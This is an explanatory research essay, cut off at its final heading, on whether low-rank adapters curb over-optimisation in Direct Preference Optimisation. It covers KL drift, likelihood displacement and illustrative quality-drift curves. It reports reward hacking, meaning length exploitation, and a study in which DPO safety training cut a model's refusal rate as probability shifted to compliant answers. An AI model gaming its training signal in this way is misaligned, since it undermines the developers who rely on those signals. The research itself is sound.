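# Do low-rank adapters protect against over-optimisation in Direct Preference Optimisation?

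## Preference training, low-rank adapters and implicit regularisation

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model judged better. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model to score answers and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

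In many DPO runs, developers freeze the model's weights and train only a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, usually known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) after the method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed these adapters in *LoRA* to save memory. Some researchers now suspect that a small adapter might also limit the damage DPO can do to a model when training goes too far.

### How preference pairs become a loss

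Developers usually start with a model already fine-tuned on good example answers. They sample two answers from it for each prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. Developers also reuse public datasets, whose answers often came from a different model. Either way, the pairs exist before DPO begins and stay the same while the model changes.

To get from choices to numbers, RLHF and DPO both commonly rely on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

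$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

RLHF then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

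Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

One can estimate the KL by sampling answers from the trained model, dividing each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. Identical models have a KL of zero. A KL of 5 means that the trained model's answers are typically about 150 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model. The setting $\beta$ (beta) is the penalty for each unit of KL. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A reward model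 is only accurate on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

They get from this objective to DPO in three steps. They begin by solving it exactly. For any reward function, the best possible model takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by reward:

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

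$Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible answer, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute. The next step is to turn the equation around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Finally, they put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both answers share a prompt, so the two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel, and only computable quantities remain. Choosing the model that makes the labellers' actual choices most probable then amounts to minimising the DPO loss, averaged over the dataset:

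$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The quantity $\beta\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ is the **implicit reward** of an answer. DPO uses this scaled log-ratio of the two models' probabilities instead of a separate reward model. Training then becomes a binary classification problem, in which the implicit reward should rank each pair of answers as the labeller did.

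One pair with invented numbers shows how this works. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so values around −40 are unremarkable for a short text. Before training, the two models are identical, both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Suppose that some training with beta at 0.1 leads to this:

| Answer | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, trained model | Log ratio | Implicit reward |
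|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −40 | −38 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −38 | −44 | −6 | −0.6 |

The preferred answer leads by 0.8 in implicit reward. Since $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, the loss has fallen to 0.371.

The loss would be the same if the preferred answer's log-probability had *fallen* by 4 and the rejected answer's by 12. The preferred answer would then be about 55 times less likely than before training. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the loss for this pair does not depend on which ones.

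### What beta does, and what it leaves alone

Beta multiplies the log ratios, so it sets how far the model must move before the loss on a pair becomes small. In the example, the log ratios differ by 8 and beta is 0.1. Raising beta to 0.5 would give a lead of 4 and a loss of only 0.018, and a difference of 1.6 would be enough to reach the original loss of 0.371. The gradient for each pair carries a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{lead})$, which shrinks as the lead grows. With a high beta, most of this shrinking therefore happens while the model is still near its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues set beta to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summaries of Reddit posts.

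The push never reaches zero, though. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that when a model can perfectly separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones, widening the gap always lowers a logistic loss like DPO's, however wide the gap already is.

The DPO loss contains no KL term. KL is an average over answers that the trained model would give, and standard DPO does not sample any during training. Descriptions of the method are often unclear about this. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), for instance, says that the objectives of both reinforcement learning and DPO involve a KL regularisation that keeps the model near the reference model. That is true of the objective from which DPO is derived, but it applies to the trained model only if the implicit reward is correct for every possible answer.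 *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls this condition unrealistic, because training on a dataset can at best make the implicit reward correct on average over the kind of answers in the dataset.

Their counterexample needs only three answers. The reference model gives all its probability to the first two, so the third never appears in the data. Suppose DPO learns implicit rewards for the first two that are both slightly too low, by the same amount. The difference between them is still correct, so the error does not affect the loss. But the two probabilities now add up to less than one, and the rest goes to the third answer. Because the reference model gives that answer zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite. Real language models assign some tiny probability to every text, so in practice the KL stays finite, but the example shows that a good fit on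 the pairs does not usefully limit it.

Tang and colleagues work out what DPO has in place of a KL penalty. Write $\rho$ for the log ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. While the model is still close to the reference model, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

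The middle term widens the gap between the two answers, and the squared term limits it. Both terms are averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The gradient of the true KL divergence also comes from a squared penalty of this kind, but one averaged over fresh answers from the model being trained. The two penalties should therefore roughly agree while the dataset resembles what the model currently writes, but they can differ once it does not.

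They found roughly this in a summarisation experiment, where they recorded the squared penalty and the KL during training. The two rose together when beta was large, but when beta was small the penalty grew quickly and was a poor guide to the KL. Those runs used a squared loss. Runs with DPO's logistic loss followed a similar pattern, with slightly bigger swings in KL. Higher values of beta still tended to leave the model closer to where it started, so beta does work in practice, but only as a loose control.

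Song and colleagues measured how loosely DPO constrains KL by comparing it with HyPO, a variant that keeps the DPO loss but also samples answers from the model during training to penalise KL directly. They trained both methods with LoRA on the Reddit summarisation task. With a model of 1.4 billion parameters, DPO ended at a KL of 44.9 and HyPO at 27.1, and GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the human-written ones 46.4% of the time, against 42.2% for DPO's. At 2.8 billion parameters, the KLs were 69.0 and 49.0. These are large values for summaries of at most 53 tokens. Without a comparison to full fine-tuning, we can't tell whether LoRA reduced the drift, but the results do show that DPO with LoRA still drifted substantially and that an explicit penalty removed much of that drift.

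### Low-rank adapters

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, built from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is usually much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so the product $BA$ is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. In a DPO run that starts from the reference model, training therefore begins at a KL of zero, and deleting the adapter at any point restores the reference model.

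The rank caps how many independent directions the correction can have. At rank 1, the correction projects the layer's input onto a single direction and adds a multiple of a single output vector. At rank 16 it is a sum of sixteen such pieces. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter has $r \times (4096 + 4096) = 8192r$ trainable numbers:

| Training method | Trainable parameters | Share of the full matrix |
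|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |

LoRA was designed to reduce the memory and storage that fine-tuning needs. The standard optimiser, Adam, stores running averages for every parameter it trains, and LoRA removes the need to store them for the frozen parameters. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank 4 on two kinds of matrix, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The researchers also expected quality to hold up, because they hypothesised that the weight change a new task requires has a low "intrinsic rank". They did not aim to prevent over-optimisation, and DPO did not yet exist.

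Rank is one of three settings that determine what an adapter can do. The constant $\alpha$ (alpha) scales the correction. Hu and colleagues found that, with Adam, tuning $\alpha$ is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, so they kept $\alpha$ fixed. The correction is multiplied by $\alpha/r$, so raising the rank from 16 to 256 while holding $\alpha$ at 16 cuts the multiplier from 1 to 1/16. A comparison between ranks can therefore easily become a comparison between effective step sizes too.

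The third setting is which matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, which combine information across positions in the text, and froze the rest of the network. In their tests, the choice of attention matrices mattered more than rank. On WikiSQL, which tests turning questions into database queries, adapting two kinds of attention matrix scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. With the same number of adapter parameters, adapting only the query matrices at rank 8 scored 70.4%, while adapting both kinds at rank 4 scored 73.7%. They did not expect very low ranks to be enough for every task, and gave the example of adapting a model to a language absent from its original training.

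A low-rank update can still be large. Multiplying $B$ by ten makes the correction ten times larger without changing its rank. When Hu and colleagues measured the correction to GPT-3's query weights, its overall size (the square root of the sum of squared entries) was larger at rank 4 (6.91) than at rank 64 (3.57). That is a narrow measurement from a different kind of training, and I would not read a trend into it, but it is enough to show that rank does not limit how far the weights can move.

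### Regularisation without a penalty

Regularisation restrains a model from fitting its training signal too closely. Explicit regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, such as the KL term in RLHF. Implicit regularisation comes instead from how someone trains or parameterises the model. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) defines it, for optimisation algorithms, as producing a more regular solution than minimising the loss alone would suggest.

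Early stopping is a familiar example of implicit regularisation. A developer halts training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the weights end up nearer their starting point than they otherwise would. Many theoretical papers compare this with an explicit penalty on the squared size of the weights. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that, in a setting with the same type of loss as DPO, gradient descent that stops early reaches a low training loss while the weights stay relatively small. The result covers a simple model with a convex loss, so it is only an analogy for DPO on a language model.

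LoRA could restrain DPO in a comparable way. The DPO loss is the same with or without an adapter, but the adapter rules out most possible weight changes. Whether to call this regularisation implicit is partly a matter of taste, since the developer chooses the rank deliberately. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) counts some design choices, such as the built-in symmetry of image-recognition networks, as explicit constraints. "Implicit" fits LoRA in one respect, because the developer limits the form of the weight update, and any limit on how far the model's *answers* move would be a side effect that has to be shown with evidence.

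### Drift, exploitation and forgetting

"Protection" could mean at least three things, and the literature often runs them together.

**Drift** is the KL divergence between the trained model's output distribution and the reference model's. Measuring it requires sampling new answers from the trained model. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues measured it every 100 training steps on a set of test prompts, summing the KL over all the tokens of each answer. Longer answers tend to have a larger sum, so figures from different tasks are hard to compare. Some drift is necessary, since a model with none has learned nothing from the preference data.

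**Exploitation** is a gain on the training signal through features that do not make answers better. Length is the standard example. If labellers chose longer answers somewhat more often, DPO can lower its loss by making all answers longer. As *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes, there is no theoretical guarantee that a lower DPO loss brings a higher expected reward. Detecting exploitation requires a judge of quality independent of the training signal, typically people or a strong language model comparing answers side by side. The judge can also favour features that do not make answers better. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a simple prompt, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and they switched to a prompt that also asked about concision. Some benchmarks also report a length-corrected win rate.

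**Forgetting** is the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Researchers measure it by running the same tests, such as arithmetic or general knowledge, before and after fine-tuning. KL divergence measured on chat prompts may not detect forgetting, because the model's behaviour on arithmetic problems may change while its chat answers stay almost the same.

Song and colleagues' second experiment shows how much these measures can differ for a single model. They ran DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, training only its last four layers (without LoRA). On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chat answers, the win rate rose from 25.3% to 30.9%. After correction for length, it rose from 26.0% to 28.4%, less than half the uncorrected gain. On MT-Bench, another automated test of conversation, the average score fell from 8.10 to 7.75. There was little sign of forgetting: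 the average over five tests of knowledge and reasoning went from 65.1 to 65.3, although grade-school mathematics slipped from 74.9 to 73.6. Someone who looked only at the five-test average would therefore miss the decline on MT-Bench.

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the training signal keeps improving while the real quality of answers falls. Restricting DPO to a low-rank update might make this less likely or less severe than training all the weights. Some researchers think it does, because an adapter limits how far the model can drift and which shortcuts it can learn. Others think that an adapter only delays over-optimisation, and that a longer run or a higher learning rate will produce the same result. A third view is that the restriction can make DPO worse, because with few directions available, training may be unable to separate two similar answers without disturbing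 many others. A quality-drift curve, which plots answer quality against KL, helps to distinguish these views. If adapters only cause delay, both kinds of training should trace the same curve at different speeds. If adapters protect, their runs should either stay at low drift however long training lasts or show better answers at equal drift. If adapters do harm, their answers should be worse at equal drift.

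## How DPO over-optimises, and three ways an adapter could change it

Researchers first drew quality-drift curves for reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a developer can optimise a language model against an imperfect reward model before its answers get worse. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements this takes, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised a language model against these smaller models with reinforcement learning. As KL from the starting model grew, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, even though the smaller reward model's score kept improving.

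DPO trains no separate reward model, so one might have hoped that it would escape this pattern. It does not.

### Quality rises, then falls

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models (a family of open language models) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven values of beta and the losses from three methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. DPO uses a logistic loss. IPO uses a squared loss, which is lowest at a fixed lead and rises if the lead grows further. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which stops falling once the lead reaches a fixed size. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset, at four checkpoints during one epoch (a single pass through the data) and again at the end.

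With all three losses, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Runs with low beta, which allows more KL, did best after about 25% of the epoch and then got worse as KL kept growing. The 1B model drifted much further than the larger ones at the same settings and started to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9B model held up better and showed little or no decline with IPO. SLiC behaved much like DPO, which is a little surprising because its hinge loss stops pushing once the lead reaches a fixed size. This suggests that DPO's endless push for a wider lead is not the whole problem.

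A developer watching the usual training metrics would have missed the decline. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the win rate and either the loss or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. Barla, Nevali and colleagues also warn against using validation loss to decide when to stop training, because it is only a loose proxy for the quality of a model's answers (*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, 2026).

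Later experiments have found the same hump. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same summarisation task, but used a gold reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. The decline therefore can't be explained by a mismatch between the judge's preferences and the labellers'. At a beta of 0.01, DPO and most of the regularised variants they tested peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined as KL grew. Among the existing methods, only χPO, which adds a stronger penalty on departures from the reference model, was an exception. Rafailov and colleagues also report similar curves for Gemma 2 2B and for a dialogue dataset. They lacked the compute to test models above 6.9 billion parameters, and their bigger models declined less, so the effect may not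 be as strong in much larger ones.

A more recent refinement concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much quality a developer can gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. The achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

With $M$ comparisons, further drift can improve quality up to a KL of about $\log M$. Beyond that, the comparisons hold too little information to guide it, and the model risks exploiting errors in what it learned from them. When Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score each one could deliver followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. This is discouraging because going from a thousand pairs to a million only doubles $\log M$, so a thousand times more data supports about twice the KL and 1.4 times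 the gain. Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training one with DPO, so the formula may not apply exactly to DPO. It is still a good reason to compare adapters with full fine-tuning only on the same set of pairs.

### Many models fit the same pairs

Why would DPO make a model worse while fitting the data better? Rafailov and colleagues argue that the data leave the solution badly underdetermined.

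Imagine a list $v$ with one entry for every possible answer to every prompt, where each entry is the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. A preference pair involves two of these entries, and its loss depends only on the difference between them. One can write pair $i$ as a vector $q_i$ with +1 at the preferred answer, −1 at the rejected answer and 0 everywhere else. The total loss is then

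$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^\top v\big)$$

where $g$ is the logistic loss for DPO. Stack the vectors $q_i$ as the rows of a matrix $Q$. Any change $u$ to the list with $Qu = 0$ leaves every difference, and therefore the loss, exactly as it was. Mathematicians call the set of all such changes the null space of $Q$.

This null space is enormous. A dataset of 100,000 pairs gives $Q$ 100,000 rows, but $Q$ has a column for each possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{249}$ different texts of 53 tokens. The data leave nearly all of these directions unconstrained. The only other constraint is that the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. If a change lowers the probability of the answers in the dataset, other answers must gain probability, and these can be answers that no labeller saw.

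The smallest example from Rafailov and colleagues has one prompt and three possible answers. The dataset contains two comparisons that contradict each other: one labeller preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, and another preferred $y_2$ to $y_1$. Nobody compared $y_3$ with anything. Let $\rho$ be the log ratio of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho) - \log\sigma(-\beta\rho)$$

which is lowest at $\rho = 0$. If the reference model finds $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally likely, then every model that also finds them equally likely is a minimiser. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) fit perfectly, but so do (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), and as the first two shrink together the model approaches (0, 0, 1), which never gives either of the answers in the data.

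To measure the drift, suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest evenly. The first solution then has a KL of about 0.001, and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) has a KL of about 6.7, although their losses are identical. A higher beta doesn't change this comparison, because it multiplies a $\rho$ of zero.

The contradiction between the labellers mainly serves to give the loss a finite minimum. With only the first comparison, the loss would keep falling as $y_1$ pulled further ahead of $y_2$. But lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount would still leave the loss unchanged, and the lost probability would still go to $y_3$.

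To test whether training finds a bad solution when one exists, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a toy version of text generation. The model picks one of three actions at each step, and the dataset contains a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all lowered the probability of both sequences and put substantial probability on sequences outside the data.

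The null-space argument treats each entry of the list as a free variable, but a language model's answers share weights, so training cannot change one without changing others. The loss allows many solutions, and which one a run reaches depends on the architecture, the starting point and the optimiser. An adapter changes which solutions are within reach. It might rule out some of the bad ones, or it might rule out the good ones and leave the bad ones available, and the null-space argument gives no reason to expect one over the other.

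Barla and colleagues also blame the way DPO handles uncertainty. DPO treats its reward estimates as exact, whereas a cautious learner would reject an answer with a slightly higher estimated reward if that estimate rested on far less evidence than the other answer's. Nguyen and colleagues point to the squared penalty that DPO uses in place of a KL term. They derive an extra term in the penalty's gradient that appears when the answers come from the reference model rather than the model in training. This term pushes down the probability of *both* answers in a pair, and it gets stronger as the model moves away from the reference. In a toy problem with four answers, the gradients of this penalty and of the true KL could point in opposing directions when beta was low.

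### Likelihood displacement

Likelihood displacement, the fall in probability of preferred answers, is common enough that several papers study it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named it in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). *Gradient-Gated DPO* shows it in a small Pythia model, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for DPO to push the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers towards zero.

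Some displacement is harmless and even to be expected. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so these answers look roughly like samples from the reference model. For such samples, the average log ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

and this is negative for any model that differs from the reference. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this fall, they got the same hump: quality improved while the preferred answers became somewhat less likely, and got worse once they had fallen too far.

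Where the lost probability goes matters more. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In each run, they trained a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the answers that gained were variants such as "yes" in lower case. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained the most.

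The same thing can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

They explain this geometrically. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, $h$, and scores each token in the vocabulary by the inner product of $h$ and that token's own vector. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves $h$ in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If those two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the difference can point in a very different direction from either.

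An invented example in one dimension makes this concrete. Put "Yes" at −1, "No" at +1 and "Never" at +2. The direction from "Never" to "No" is −1, which is also the direction of "Yes". A step of size 1 changes the scores as follows:

| Token | Position | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −1 | +1 | 33% | 84% |
| No (preferred) | +1 | −1 | 33% | 11% |
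| Never (rejected) | +2 | −2 | 33% | 4% |

"No" is now 2.7 times as likely as "Never", so the loss has fallen, but the model mostly answers "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two answers in a training pair. The score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, and removing those with high scores prevented the loss of refusals. This worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of preferred answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) connects displacement to the finding that DPO often hurts mathematics and reasoning. Few answers to a mathematics problem are correct, so any probability a correct answer loses will likely go to a wrong one.

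Displacement has other candidate explanations besides similarity. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to the part of the gradient that pushes rejected answers down, which makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) finds that probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident in, while both answers in the pair become less likely.

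*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes over-optimisation to missing normalisation. The normalising sum $Z(x)$ cancels out of the DPO loss, so nothing in the loss keeps the total over the two answers stable.

They illustrate this with three answers, A, B and C, which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only training pair prefers B to A. Suppose training lowers the unnormalised score of A to 0.05 and that of B to 0.10 (these two numbers are invented) and leaves C at 0.3. Dividing each score by their total, 0.45, gives probabilities of 11% for A, 22% for B and 67% for C. B is now more likely than A, as the labeller wanted, but less likely than before training, and the probability of C has more than doubled even though C is not in the training data. If A and B had kept their combined probability of 0.7,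 with B still twice as likely as A, the probabilities would have been 23%, 47% and 30%. The DPO loss is the same in both cases because it depends on the ratio of B to A, which has not changed.

Im and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changes in the combined probability of the two answers, adjusted for length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20% in relative terms and general benchmark results by more than 9%. When they measured displacement token by token, most log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the worst-hit token in an answer typically fell by around 10. One such token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely. This helps explain how a model can write better answers while the probability of the preferred ones collapses, since the probabilities of most tokens have changed much less.

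These explanations seem largely complementary. A language model's probabilities always add up to one, so the missing restraint is in the loss, which lets the probabilities of both answers fall together, as the null-space argument already allows. The geometry then helps determine which pairs displace probability and where it goes. Adapters don't change the loss, so if they reduce displacement, they must do so through the geometry, by changing which answers' probabilities move together.

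### Reward hacking or overfitting?

Researchers disagree about what to call this. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO does not suffer from reward over-optimisation in the RLHF sense. In RLHF, the language model explores unfamiliar answers and sometimes finds one that the reward model overrates. DPO does not explore or use a reward model to score new answers. On this view, its decline is overfitting, meaning that the model fits its training pairs too closely and generalises poorly.

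The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups DPO's decline at high KL with reward hacking. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) combines the two positions by describing reward hacking in DPO as a result of an implicit reward that overfits and generalises badly. Rafailov and colleagues concede that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for methods like DPO, but they find the same pattern of decline.

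Dai and colleagues are right that DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but "overfitting" in its everyday sense does not fit the evidence very well either. In the runs that peaked after 25% of an epoch, quality started to fall before the model had seen any pair twice, so repetition cannot be the cause. And if the problem were just a poor fit to new pairs, validation loss ought to be a better guide to when to stop than it is.

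Calling over-optimisation "overfitting" suggests that LoRA would help, because a model with fewer trainable parameters usually has less room to overfit. But if the model is instead learning shortcuts, less capacity could make the problem worse. Rafailov and colleagues found that weaker models relied more heavily on one such shortcut, answer length.

### A ceiling, a delay or a better path

To turn the competing views about adapters into something measurable, it helps to have a formula for the hump. Gao and colleagues found one that fits reinforcement learning well:

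$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

$R$ is the gain in quality over the reference model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data, unrelated to LoRA's alpha or DPO's beta. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the same formula to their DPO runs, using GPT-4 win rates to measure quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

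The formula describes the data but has no deeper theory behind it. A curve quadratic in $d$ fitted the DPO runs about equally well, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formula probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. What follows assumes only that the curve has a single hump.

To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$R'(d) = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right)$$

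At that point the quality is $R(d^*) = b\,d^*$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the peak is at $d = 2.72$ (a KL of about 7.4), where the quality is also 2.72. By $d = 7.39$, quality has fallen back to that of the reference model. These values of $a$ and $b$, and all the numbers in the cases below, are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

Suppose full fine-tuning increases $d$ by 1 every 1,000 steps. Steady growth is plausible because Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. After 5,000 steps, the fully fine-tuned model is at $d = 5$, well past the peak, with a quality of 1.95. An adapter could change this in three ways.

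**A ceiling.** The adapted model follows the same curve, but $d$ stops growing before the peak, however long training continues. If it stops at $d = 2$, quality settles at 2.61, within 4% of the best possible. But a ceiling at $d = 1$ would hold quality at 2.00, and one at $d = 5$, past the peak, would not help.

**The adapter could delay over-optimisation.** In this case, the adapted model follows the same curve at half the speed. After 5,000 steps it is at $d = 2.5$ with a quality of 2.71, which looks clearly better than the 1.95 of the model trained without an adapter. After 10,000 steps it reaches $d = 5$, and its quality is also 1.95.

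**A better path.** The adapted model follows a higher curve, so its answers are better at the same drift. If $a$ were 2.2 for the adapter, quality at $d = 5$ would be 2.95. The model would still over-optimise, but its quality would reach a higher peak of 3.32, and would reach it later, at $d = 3.32$.

The table shows all of them over one long run. The ceiling case moves at half speed until it stops, and the better path moves at full speed.

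| Run | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | $d$ = 2, quality 2.61 | $d$ = 5, quality 1.95 | $d$ = 10, quality −3.03 |
| Adapter, ceiling | $d$ = 1, quality 2.00 | $d$ = 2, quality 2.61 | $d$ = 2, quality 2.61 |
| Adapter, delay | $d$ = 1, quality 2.00 | $d$ = 2.5, quality 2.71 | $d$ = 5, quality 1.95 |
| Adapter, better path | $d$ = 2, quality 3.01 | $d$ = 5, quality 2.95 | $d$ = 10, quality −1.03 |

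At 5,000 steps, all three adapters beat full fine-tuning, and the one that only delays the decline looks better than the one with a ceiling. At 2,000 steps, the delayed adapter is worse than full fine-tuning, and it overtakes it only at around 3,700 steps. Comparing models at equal steps therefore mixes up how fast a model changes with how good its answers are after a given amount of change.

Comparing the two methods after the same number of steps can even make a harmful adapter look protective. If restricting the update makes DPO worse, the adapter's curve of quality against drift is lower than full fine-tuning's. With $a = 1.8$ and drift half as fast, the adapter's quality after 5,000 steps would be 2.21, compared with 1.95 for full fine-tuning. But at the adapter's drift of 2.5, full fine-tuning would have scored 2.71.

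### What to measure

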